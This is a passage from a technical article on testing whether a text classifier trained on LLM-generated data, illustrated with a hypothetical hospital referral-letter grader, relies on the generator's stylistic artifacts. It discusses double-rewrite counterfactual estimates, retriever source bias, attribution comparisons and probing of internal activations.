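In each case the developer averages over many letters. Statisticians call the average for letters that originally had the feature the effect on the treated, and the average for letters that lacked it the effect on the untreated. The two can differ a good deal, and the overall effect weights them by the number of letters of each kind. Suppose the phrase adds 20 points in letters that originally had it and 9 points in letters that didn't. The overall effect is then 9.2 points among real letters, 2% of which have the phrase, and 14.5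 points among synthetic letters, half of which have it. A developer should therefore report the two averages separately.

To see why rewriting twice helps, divide a letter into three parts, as Reber and colleagues do. W is the feature, Z is everything that rewriting never touches, such as the topic, and ξ is everything that rewriting may change by accident, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues then make two assumptions:

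- The accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. An LLM that corrects spelling when it adds the feature is equally likely to correct it when it removes the feature.
- The model's output is a sum, f = A(W, Z) + B(ξ), so the accidental changes add the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

Write ξ for the original letter's accidental properties, ξ′ for those after one rewrite and ξ″ for those after two. For a letter without the feature, the estimates are:

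single = A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + [B(ξ′) − B(ξ)]

double = A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + [B(ξ′) − B(ξ″)]

The part outside the brackets is the true effect. In the single-rewrite estimate, the bracket compares text that an LLM has tidied with text that it hasn't, and collecting more letters doesn't remove this error. In the double-rewrite estimate, an LLM has tidied both texts, and ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, so the bracket averages to zero.

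Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average, and that its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. They present the theorem only as proof that the method can work in some circumstances, and otherwise rely on experiments.

### Tests with planted correlations

Reber and colleagues tested whether a reward model scores a film review differently if the review starts with a vowel, which presumably shouldn't affect the score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and left the other reviews clean. The reward model penalises typos, and GPT-4o, which rewrote the reviews, corrects typos without being asked.

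For example, one review starts with a vowel, has typos in 30% of its words, and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with a consonant but also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. When GPT-4o restores the vowel, the score stays at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the vowel had lowered the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the whole collection, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelt words increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

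A second experiment is closer to the hospital's problem because it used a classifier. DistilBERT, a small language model, judged whether film reviews were positive, and Reber and colleagues estimated how much a review's length affected the model's judgment. They assembled about 9,000 reviews in eleven mixtures, ranging from one in which half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative review was short. The naive estimate rose as the correlation between length and sentiment increased. Both rewrite estimates stayed close to zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

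The correct answer in both experiments is about zero, so a method that always returned zero would have passed. A further experiment partly addresses this objection. Reber and colleagues estimated how much helpfulness affects a reward model's scores, an effect they expected to be positive, while varying how often helpful answers were also complex. As helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, the naive estimate increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed much closer to constant. But nobody knows the true size of the effect, so a stable estimate could still be too small. For the hospital, an underestimate is the more dangerous error because it makes a grader look safer than it is.

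Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60. Reading the results takes longer, but Reber and colleagues recommend it. When they asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a text that was a question, it often answered the question instead. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes contained the words "annoyingly the same size".

### The referral letters again

Suppose that the hospital's grader is tested on real routine letters that lack the stock phrase, with these invented results:

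| Version of the letters | Graded urgent |
|---|---|
| As the doctors wrote them | 10% |
| After an LLM inserts the phrase | 24% |
| After the LLM removes the phrase again | 15% |

The single-rewrite estimate is 24 − 10 = 14 points, and the double-rewrite estimate is 24 − 15 = 9 points. If the LLM really removed the phrase, the 5-point difference comes from its other changes to the letters, because the letters lack the phrase both before the first rewrite and after the second.

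The estimate is also more precise with more letters. If the hospital has 200 such letters, a 9-point effect might mean that the grader marks 22 letters urgent only with the phrase and 4 only without it. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 4 to 14 points. With 1,000 letters and the same proportions, it runs from about 7 to 11. The developer should repeat the test on letters about urgent patients, where the effect indicates how many of those patients the grader overlooks because their doctors don't use the phrase.

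RATE was built for a different purpose, and it could give misleading results in several ways when the grader has learned from synthetic text.

The estimate covers only the phrase, not the generator's whole signature. An LLM adds its own style both when it inserts the phrase and when it removes it, so the effect of that style cancels out by design. But a grader trained on LLM-written letters might rely on that style. There is good evidence that rewriting adds it. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) trained a classifier on pairs of an original text and an LLM's rewrite of it, so only writing style distinguished them. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.880 on new problems (the AUC is the chance that it scores a random rewrite above a random original, so 0.5 is guessing), and the signature it learned carried over to other generators.

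Rewriting can also change a classifier's predictions unintentionally. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers predicted writers' personalities from their texts. After an LLM had rewritten the texts, the classifiers were more likely to classify the writers as open and agreeable, and less likely to classify them as extraverted. The developer should therefore investigate the 5 points that RATE sets aside. They might reflect reliance on the rest of the generator's style, but lost clinical detail could also produce them.

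If the LLM fails to remove the phrase from some letters, the effect comes out too small. Let q be the share of letters in which removal fails, and suppose that these letters are otherwise typical. Then:

measured effect = (1 − q) × true effect

If removal fails in a quarter of the letters, a measured effect of 9 points means a true effect of 12. A text search can find these failures when the artifact is a fixed phrase. For a vague or formal tone, the developer would need people to judge the rewrites, or a classifier for that one feature.

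Repeated rewriting may also strengthen the LLM's style. The cancellation works only if letters rewritten twice have, on average, the same accidental properties as letters rewritten once. If the second pass makes the text still more like the generator's, and the grader calls such text urgent more often, then the 15% is too high and the true effect of the phrase exceeds 9 points. If the discriminator's score for the letters keeps rising from the first rewrite to the second, even though the phrase has gone, the style is getting stronger.

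The assumption that effects add up is perhaps the least plausible one for this kind of grader. The grader may respond to the phrase only in text that looks synthetic, much as Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training data. RATE measures the phrase's effect in letters that an LLM has rewritten, and the effect in doctors' original letters could be quite different. The developer can check by pasting the phrase into those originals. If that adds only 3 points, the grader relies on the phrase mostly in combination with the LLM's style.

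### Who or what should make the edits

When the artifact is a phrase or a layout, simple rules are better than an LLM for editing it. A program that adds one sentence to the end of a letter leaves every other word as it was, so there are no accidental changes to cancel. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's formatting edits were of this kind. But the result may look odd. If a letter already ends with a polite request, adding a second one creates a repetition that might itself affect the grader. Comparing it with a version that has an irrelevant sentence in the same place helps to separate the effect of the request from the effect of the oddness.

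A clinician can make a letter less vague or less formal, which rules can't, and is more likely than an LLM to notice when a change of wording alters the medical meaning. Reber and colleagues point to an earlier test set of this sort, in which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change, for instance, the writer's opinion of the ambience. But clinicians' time is expensive, and if one clinician edits every letter, the grader may be responding partly to that clinician's style.

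If only an LLM can make the change, one from a different family than the generator may be a better choice. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to recognise which of seven LLMs had written a text about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original texts, 53.1% after a model from another family had paraphrased them, and 29.0% after a model had rewritten them in the style of company filings. A rewriter from another family therefore removes many of the marks that distinguish one generator from another.

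The rewritten text is still recognisable as machine-written, however. A separate classifier that distinguished LLM texts from human ones kept an AUC above 0.9999 after every kind of rewriting. That figure probably overstates how recognisable machine writing is, because Armstrong compared generated summaries with paragraphs taken from company filings, and the classifier could have learned the difference between a summary and an extract. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* rules out that explanation by using matched pairs, and reports a lower AUC of 0.880. Either way, a developer can't assume that asking an LLM to "write like a doctor" will remove the general signs of machine writing.

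The rewriter should also differ from the model under test, because a grader fine-tuned from a particular LLM might assign unusually high probability to that LLM's own rewrites. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of whether classifiers can recognise an author's native language, tested a Gemma-based classifier on abstracts rewritten by Qwen and a Qwen-based classifier on abstracts rewritten by Gemma. The study also used three strengths of rewriting, from light proofreading to a full revision for fluency, and the hospital could do the same. If the grader's answers change more with each step while the clinical content stays fixed, they depend on how much the LLM has altered the style.

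### Restyling real cases

If a signature is made up of many small features, changing them all at once is a better way to detect reliance on it than editing them one at a time. The developer takes real letters with known grades, rewrites them in the generator's style without changing their content, and runs the unchanged grader on the result. If the grader learned a skill that works only on text that looks synthetic, it should grade the rewritten letters more accurately than the originals.

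The effect is clearest in the grader from the first section that depends on numbered headings. It gets about 52% of real letters right as doctors write them, and about 95% once the developer puts them under numbered headings. The developer should measure accuracy here, because the average probability of "urgent" can stay the same even when the grader relies heavily on the headings.

*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) uses an LLM to do the restyling. The LLM receives examples of the classifier's training text and rewrites each new input to resemble them, while the classifier stays fixed. The method was meant to make classifiers more accurate on unfamiliar inputs, but it can also test whether style was lowering their accuracy.

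The nearest published test had a negative result. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) fine-tuned a model to identify what a customer wants from the customer's first message. They trained it on 13,000 messages customers had sent to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages customers had sent to chatbots, which tend to be blunter and less grammatical. An LLM then rewrote the chatbot messages in the style of the training messages, unless they already scored well enough on grammar, politeness and vocabulary. Accuracy fell by 1.9% relative to the original messages. Zhang and Yu suspect that the rewriting removed or obscured cues to what the customer wanted.

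This result applies only partly to the hospital, because the training messages came from people, but it shows that a restyling test can fail for reasons unrelated to reliance. Accuracy rises if the grader needs the generator's style and falls if the rewrite loses information, and the test measures only the combined effect. The same study also suggests that style mattered to the model. When Zhang and Yu trained the model on a mixture of the original messages, terse rewrites and formal rewrites, its accuracy on the chatbot messages rose by 2.9%.

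A second rewrite can help separate the two effects, as it does in RATE. Suppose the grader gets 70% of real letters right, 74% after an LLM puts them into the generator's style, and 66% after an LLM puts those versions back into a doctor's style. Any clinical detail that the first rewrite lost is missing from both rewritten versions, so the better estimate of the effect of style is 74 − 66 = 8 points, rather than 74 − 70 = 4. This estimate may still be wrong, because the second rewrite can lose further details, which would make the effect look too large, and is unlikely to restore a doctor's style completely, which would make the effect look too small.

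A rise in accuracy can also mislead. An LLM may spell out abbreviations and put the main complaint first, which would make the letter easier for any reader to grade. One precaution is to restyle the letters into clear prose that does not resemble the generator's. If this raises accuracy as much as the generator's style does, clarity is the more likely explanation.

The developer can also run the test in reverse, by making synthetic letters look real and seeing whether accuracy falls. Simply prompting an LLM to rewrite the letters probably won't make them look real, because rewritten text remains recognisable. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) instead trains a rewriter to do this. An LLM produces five versions of each message that a person wrote, and the rewriter learns to turn the LLM's versions back into the person's. A hospital would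 need a supply of real letters to train such a rewriter, but hospitals usually turn to synthetic letters because they have too few real ones.

### Models that prefer an LLM's version of a text

Search researchers have compared human and LLM versions of the same text on a much larger scale. A retriever is a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a query. Many retrievers rank an LLM's rewrite of a passage above the human original even though the meaning is the same. This is called source bias. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, attributed this bias to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. LLMs tend to write predictable text, so their passages have low perplexity.

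Wang and colleagues first varied perplexity by having Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At lower temperatures the rewrites had lower perplexity, and a retriever called ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in each of three datasets. To check that relevance hadn't changed, three annotators compared human and LLM versions of 20 passages for each dataset and temperature. They judged 95 to 100% of the pairs equally relevant.

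To measure the size of the effect, Wang and colleagues used a method from economics called instrumental variables. It needs an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by way of the cause under study. Their instrument was whether a person or an LLM had written the passage. They predicted each passage's perplexity from its source alone, and then estimated how the relevance score changed with the predicted perplexity. Because there are only two sources, this amounts to a ratio:

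effect of perplexity = (average score of LLM versions − average score of human versions) / (average perplexity of LLM versions − average perplexity of human versions)

Across six retrievers and three datasets, 16 of the 18 estimated effects were negative, meaning that lower perplexity went with higher scores. Ten of those 16 were statistically significant. Neither of the two positive estimates was significant.

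The weak point is the instrument, because rewriting a passage with Llama 2 changes more than its perplexity. The ratio attributes the effects of all those changes, including word choice and length, to perplexity. The single-rewrite estimate has the same problem. The temperature experiment is better evidence because it compares one LLM rewrite with another, although temperature also affects more than perplexity. When Wang and colleagues used their estimates to correct the retrievers' scores, they often overcorrected. On one dataset, ANCE's preference went from −21 (in favour of LLM text) to +35 (in favour of human text).

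Later studies also cast doubt on perplexity as the explanation. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared human and LLM versions of the same passages. On one dataset, Contriever, a widely used retriever, gave the higher score to the version with lower perplexity only 42.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. However, the study calculated perplexity using the retriever's own internal processing with part of an older language model attached, and that combination may not measure perplexity well. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found correlations between perplexity and score of only −0.033 to −0.021 across 57.6 million query-document pairs. This evidence is weaker because it compares different documents rather than versions of the same one.

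Wang and colleagues' retrievers had not been trained on synthetic text. By their account, the retrievers had learned from purely human-written collections to use perplexity. So a model can favour a generator's style without having been trained on generated text. Huang and colleagues propose an explanation. In a standard training collection, the passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest, and LLM text also tends to be more predictable. After training on that collection, Contriever's preference for human text fell from 0.280 to 0.012 on a scale from −1 to 1.

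A counterfactual edit can show that the hospital's grader relies on a feature, but not that it learned to do so from synthetic letters. To check that, the developer can test the same edits on a reference model, a similar model trained on real data. If the stock phrase raises the hospital grader's score by 9 points and the reference model's by 8, synthetic training probably didn't cause most of the effect.

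Xion and Nejdl made this kind of comparison with four retrievers. They trained one copy of each on human-written passages and another on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages, then tested each copy on a pool that contained both versions of every passage. After training on human text from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers, Contriever ranked the human version of the right passage first for 41.7% of queries and the Llama 2 version first for 14.6%. After training on the Llama 2 rewrites, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%.

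The table gives the difference between those two percentages for each retriever. A positive number means that the human version came first more often.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, trained on human text | Natural Questions, trained on LLM text | SciFact, trained on human text | SciFact, trained on LLM text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | +8.7 | −1.1 | −2.7 | −4.0 |
| Contriever | +27.1 | −14.6 | −4.7 | −16.0 |
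| AugTriever (TQGen+) | +7.6 | +4.6 | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever (All) | +5.0 | −0.6 | −2.3 | −12.4 |

Preference shifted towards the LLM's text in all eight comparisons, although some of the shifts were small. The shift for E5 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was about four queries out of 300. One retriever still favoured human text on Natural Questions after training on LLM text.

This is the closest evidence so far that training on a generator's text makes a model respond to the generator's style, because the two copies of each retriever differed only in who wrote their training passages. It doesn't identify the features responsible, and the same LLM wrote both the training and the test passages, so a different LLM's style might have had less effect. Retrievers also rank two versions of the same passage against each other, so even a slight preference can decide the order. A grader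 gets only one version of each letter, so a slight preference would change its answer only in borderline cases.

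## Third view: compare which features the two models weigh

A counterfactual edit tests only one feature, which someone has to think of first. Attributions instead score every word of a letter without any rewriting, so a developer can run a thousand letters through the discriminator and the grader and see which words score high in both. On the third view, a feature that scores high in both models is evidence that the grader has learned one of the generator's artifacts.

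Attributions can also point to features that nobody was looking for. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) examined detectors of machine-written local news. The prompt told the generator to avoid the filler words that people associate with AI, so a search for those words would have found little. Attributions pointed to specific detail instead. One detector gave a made-up story about a "Cowboys For Trump" trial only a 0.02% chance of being machine-written, and the specific details pushed the score towards "human".

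### Four ways to score a word

Write f(x) for the model's output on letter x, and xᵢ for the list of numbers that represents word i inside the model.

- **Gradient.** The score is the size of the gradient, ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖, which measures how fast the output changes when the word's numbers change very slightly. A variant, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the numbers themselves, so the score can be positive or negative.
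- **Integrated gradients.** If a model is already certain, its gradient may be close to zero even for the word that made it certain. This method therefore starts from an uninformative baseline b, such as a row of blank tokens, and moves to the real letter in small steps. The score is (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average gradient along the way).
- **Removal.** The score is f(x) − f(x with word i hidden). *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which calls this method occlusion, points out that it needs no access to the model's gradients.
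- **Shapley values.** The score is the average change in the output when word i joins the words already present, taken over every order in which the words could be added. There are far too many orders to try them all, so a program called SHAP estimates the average. A related method, LIME, hides random sets of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting outputs.

These methods can give different scores for the same word without any being wrong. Suppose a grader gives a 0.9 probability of "urgent" if a letter contains a warning symptom or the stock phrase, and 0.1 if it contains neither. In a letter with both, hiding the phrase changes nothing, so its removal score is 0. Its Shapley value is 0.4, the average of the 0.8 it contributes when added before the symptom and the 0 it contributes when added after. Neither score alone shows both that the grader doesn't rely on the phrase in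 this letter and that the phrase would raise the probability by 0.8 in a letter without the symptom.

### Comparing the two models

A developer could make the comparison like this:

1. Run the discriminator and the grader on the same letters, including some real ones.
2. Compute attributions for the discriminator's "synthetic" score and the grader's "urgent" score, using the same method and settings.
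3. Pool the words into features, for example by adding up the scores of all the words in the stock phrase. This also makes the models comparable if they split text into different tokens.
4. Drop the plus or minus sign of each pooled score, then average over letters. The signs mean different things in the two models, and opposite effects on urgent and routine letters would cancel out.
5. Compare the two lists of features.

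*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines the usual measures, which researchers developed to compare two attribution methods. Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring features that appear in both lists. Rank correlation compares the order of all the features and runs from −1 (reversed) to +1 (identical).

Here are invented results for the referral letters, as percentages of each model's total attribution. The reference model learned to grade from real letters.

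| Feature | Discriminator | Grader | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered layout | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug names | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Symptoms | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Stock phrase | 8 | 25 | 2 |
| Duration of illness | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Greeting | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The numbered layout, an artifact that marks the source, is the discriminator's most important feature and the grader's least important, so this grader doesn't seem to rely on it.

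The discriminator and the grader share two of their top three features, an overlap of 67%. But the discriminator overlaps just as much with the reference model, which was trained without any synthetic letters. Symptoms and drug names are prominent in any referral letter, and both kinds of model can use them. The discriminator may use drug names because the generator is vague about them, while the grader uses them because they matter clinically. With only six features, even two random rankings would share half of their top three on average. The rank correlations with the discriminator, −0.03 for the grader and −0.26 for the reference model, are not much more informative.

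The suspicious feature is the stock phrase, which has 25% of the grader's attribution and 2% of the reference model's. The top-three overlap misses it because it ranks fourth for the discriminator. The choice of k also affects the result. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that measured agreement rose with k for pairs of methods with low or medium agreement. For the features here, any two lists overlap completely at k = 6. Comparing the grader's weight on each feature with a baseline is more useful than computing a single overlap.

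Three baselines correct for different things. The reference model shows which content a grader would use anyway, though a hospital with few real letters may only be able to train a poor one. The second baseline is a discriminator trained on the same letters with the "real" and "synthetic" labels shuffled. It has no true difference to learn, so if rare words still score highly in it, the cause is the network or the attribution method rather than the generator. The third is the grader's language model before fine-tuning, prompted to grade the same letters. If the stock phrase already had 20% of the attribution in that model, the synthetic letters account for little of the 25% it has after fine-tuning.

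The developer should train several graders and several reference models, because two training runs on the same data can produce different attributions. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) ranked pairs of attribution methods by how much they disagreed, and repeated this for many models trained on the same task. On one measure, the rankings for different models had a correlation of only about 0.65. The developer should then look for a difference in attributions between the two groups that is larger than the variation within each group.

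### Finding a shortcut that is known to be there

The comparison is reliable only if the attribution method ranks a shortcut highly when the model uses it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this by planting shortcuts in short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens into the copies and set each copy's label according to its tokens. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

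In the simplest shortcut, a single token gave the label. In another, a token gave the label only if a second token was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens decided the label. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM (an older design that reads text one word at a time) on texts containing these shortcuts. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original texts scored 50%. This shows that the models trained on texts with shortcuts were using them.

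The table gives precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranked at the top. Each range covers the three collections and, for two-token shortcuts, both versions. For integrated gradients and LIME, the table uses a configuration that did comparatively well.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
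| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The plain gradient was the best method for BERT and close to the worst for the LSTM. Its precision on two-token shortcuts in the LSTM was about 0.5, the score a method gets if it finds only one token of each pair. Gradient times input was perfect on single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but it did worse on BERT and wasn't reliably as good on two-token shortcuts.

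Small implementation choices mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, and the table's scores use the length of that list as a vector (its L2 norm). When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers instead, precision for BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. A developer should therefore test a method on a shortcut planted in the same kind of model before choosing it, even if it worked in another study.

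The planted tokens were also easy to find, because they appeared nowhere else in the language and always indicated the label. A trait such as formality or vagueness doesn't correspond to a single token that can be highlighted.

### Shortcuts that nobody knows about

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested attributions on images and found that they did less well. One task was to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and the team pasted a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray of a child in the pre-puberty group. To confirm that models relied on a planted signal like this one, they added it to new images. This switched the prediction more than 85% of the time in models they counted as reliant, and less than 10% of the time in normal models.

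They then measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is a moderate resemblance. Three gradient-based methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 for the reliant X-ray model, but they still scored 0.46 to 0.56 for the normal model, which ignored the tag. In a third task, recognising dog breeds, the plain gradient ranked the two models in the wrong order, scoring 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the reliant one.

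This is a serious problem for the third view, because a conspicuous feature can score highly in a model that doesn't use it. If the discriminator uses the numbered headings and the grader doesn't, the headings can still rank high on both lists, and the developer will suspect the wrong feature. Comparing the grader with a normal model reduces this risk, since the headings would score highly in the normal model too.

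Attributions also missed features that the model did rely on. When the planted signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, every method had trouble showing that the model used it, even though the team knew what to look for. A generator's general style is probably more like the blur than the tag, so attributions may miss it too.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend each model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who knew about the possible spurious signals, those who saw gradient-based maps gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the reliant model a 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who saw scores for named concepts, such as the planted signal itself, rejected the reliant model, with a median rating of 2.

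Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is often in the attributions but people can't see it. For each of several artifacts, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to predict from a model's attributions which group the model belonged to, and tested it on models it hadn't seen. With integrated gradients, the classifier was 72 to 83% accurate on one set of simple shapes and 99 to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was nearly perfect even when the attributions came from images without the artifact, in classes unrelated to it.

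That is good evidence for comparing graders with reference models, and for using several graders and several reference models. It is weaker evidence that attributions can reveal an unknown artifact, because the classifier had learned from models with the same artifact. A hospital could build such a classifier only for artifacts it already suspected.

### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often give conflicting results. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a BERT model classified the sentiment of a sentence containing the name "eastwood". One method gave that word the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) studied such conflicts systematically. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports median rank correlations below 0.5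 between methods that people treat as interchangeable.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also argues that much of this disagreement is expected, because the methods calculate different things, as removal and Shapley values did for the stock phrase. Disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same settings, such as the same baseline and the same way of hiding words. Likewise, if the developer uses SHAP for the discriminator and gradients for the grader, the two lists might differ even if both models weigh the features identically.

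### Attributions for detectors of machine-written text

The discriminator's feature list may be wrong. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested attributions for three detectors by shuffling sentences from human and ChatGPT texts into hybrid documents. If a detector classified a hybrid as machine-written, the highest-scoring word should have come from a machine-written sentence. SHAP's top word came from a sentence that matched the classification 69.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for random scores and 54.6% for LIME. The test assumes that a detector bases its classification on sentences of the matching kind, which may not be true for every document.

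In the same study, 36 people predicted what a detector would decide. Their accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% after they saw LIME's explanations, yet they rated LIME the most useful of the three methods tested. With SHAP, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

Hiding words is an especially awkward way to study a discriminator, because a letter full of blanks resembles neither a doctor's letter nor a generated one. Some of the attribution may therefore reflect the damage to the text rather than the hidden word. Schoenegger and colleagues note that missing words might themselves help a detector tell human from machine writing, and they found that random replacement words made text look more human to their detectors.

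Attributions look more dependable when the detector works on named features. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026), SHAP's results were consistent with those from ablation (removing groups of features and measuring the detector's performance again). But a list of influential features may apply only to one dataset. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 30 linguistic features and found that the most influential ones differed markedly between two benchmarks. The hospital should therefore take its list from a discriminator trained on its own letters, not from a public detector.

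### Large language models

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and results for larger ones are mixed. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews and traced how an LLM used them. Attention heads, which move information between words, picked up the names in later layers and changed the prediction. An attribution method built on those heads separated shortcut words from other words better than existing methods did. The method was designed around this kind of shortcut, so it may not do as well with others.

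*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compared attribution methods on LLMs that write text one token at a time. Some methods picked out a small amount of text that was enough to support the answer, while others spread their scores densely over the input. If a method scores nearly every word alike, small differences decide which features reach the top five, so top-k overlap means very little.

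*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the effects of interventions, though it used GPT-2, an old model, and studied features of its internal activations instead of words. Across 116 features, SHAP's importance scores correlated at only 0.24 with the size of the effect in a linear version of the experiment, and at 0.21 in a version with a small neural network, which was not statistically significant. The design may explain part of the mismatch, because the attributions covered only the last token while the interventions changed every token. Even so, a correlation of 0.24 would give a developer a poor idea of which features matter most.

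### Penalising gradients on generated regions

Attributions can also be part of training. If a developer knows which parts of a synthetic example are irrelevant to the answer, training can discourage the model from giving them any weight. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, did this with photographs in which an image generator had changed the background. A program compared each edited picture with its original and made a mask M, equal to 1 where the pixels had stayed about the same and 0 where the generator had changed them. The training loss was then:

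total loss = classification loss + α · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f‖²

Here ∇f is the gradient of the score for the correct class with respect to the pixels, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when small changes to the generated background would change the score.

The gain was largest on the set of landbirds and waterbirds whose backgrounds tend to match the bird. Accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with edited pictures added, and 80.7% on average with the penalty as well. (The paper's text gives the last gain as 9.6 points, but these figures differ by 9.3.) On two other sets, where the background was less misleading, the penalty added only 0.3 and 0.9 points.

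A control shows that the location of the penalty matters. In a task of locating birds, Nagano and colleagues pasted part of one photograph into another, so they knew the origin of every pixel. Average accuracy was 62.3% without the penalty and 65.1% with it, but only 60.5% when they penalised random pixels and 61.1% when they penalised the whole picture. Under the strictest definition of a correct location, however, accuracy fell from 28.6% to 23.1% with the penalty.

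These results suggest that gradients are related to reliance, since reducing them on misleading regions improved accuracy. They don't show that reliance disappeared, because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Small changes to a background can barely affect a model's output, yet the output can still change completely when the background is replaced.

The hospital could try something similar if it gave the generator a list of clinical facts and asked it to write a letter that included them. The words that came from the list would be the relevant region, and the penalty would apply to everything else, including the stock phrase and the headings. The penalty would not address artifacts in the facts themselves, such as naming a class of drugs instead of the drug.

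### When agreement is a useful lead

Agreement between the discriminator and the grader on a feature deserves attention if the grader gives that feature clearly more weight than the baselines do and the gap persists across training runs. It deserves more attention if the attribution method has already found a planted shortcut in a similar model. The stock phrase would be a good candidate by these criteria, and the developer could test it by inserting it into real letters and checking whether the grades change.

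Agreement between the two models' attributions doesn't by itself establish reliance, partly because attributions score words and one word can carry several features. "Antipsychotics" is both vague, which is a mark of the generator, and clinically informative. It could score highly in the discriminator for its vagueness and in the grader for its clinical content. Finding out whether the vagueness affects the grade requires comparing the grades of two letters that are identical except that one says "antipsychotics" and the other names a particular drug.

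A low score also doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. When a letter has both a warning symptom and the phrase, the grader that accepts either one still marks it urgent after the phrase is removed, so the phrase's removal score is zero. If the developer computed attributions only on such letters, the phrase would look harmless, but the grader would still mark a routine letter urgent if it ended with that polite phrase.

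## Fourth view: look for the artifact in the model's internal representations

Some artifacts, such as vagueness, are difficult to edit and have no single word for an attribution method to score. A letter may be vague because of what it leaves out, and an LLM that makes it specific has to invent clinical details. But the grader's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a letter, may differ consistently between vague and specific letters. If they do, a developer can find the difference, remove it from the activations and check whether the grades change. The letter's text stays the same, so the developer doesn't have to account for side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos or lost symptoms.

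Finding the difference shows only that the grader encodes the artifact. To learn whether the grader uses it, the developer has to remove it from the representations, and removing it carelessly causes new errors.

### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read a feature from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, which means that they add up the activations with weights. To probe for an artifact, a developer could proceed as follows:

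1. Collect real and synthetic letters on the same clinical topics, and balance them so that the artifact is equally common in urgent and routine letters.
2. Run the grader on every letter and record its activations at each layer.
3. Train a probe on some of the letters to tell from the activations whether a letter has the artifact, and test it on the rest.
4. Repeat this with the language model as it was before fine-tuning.
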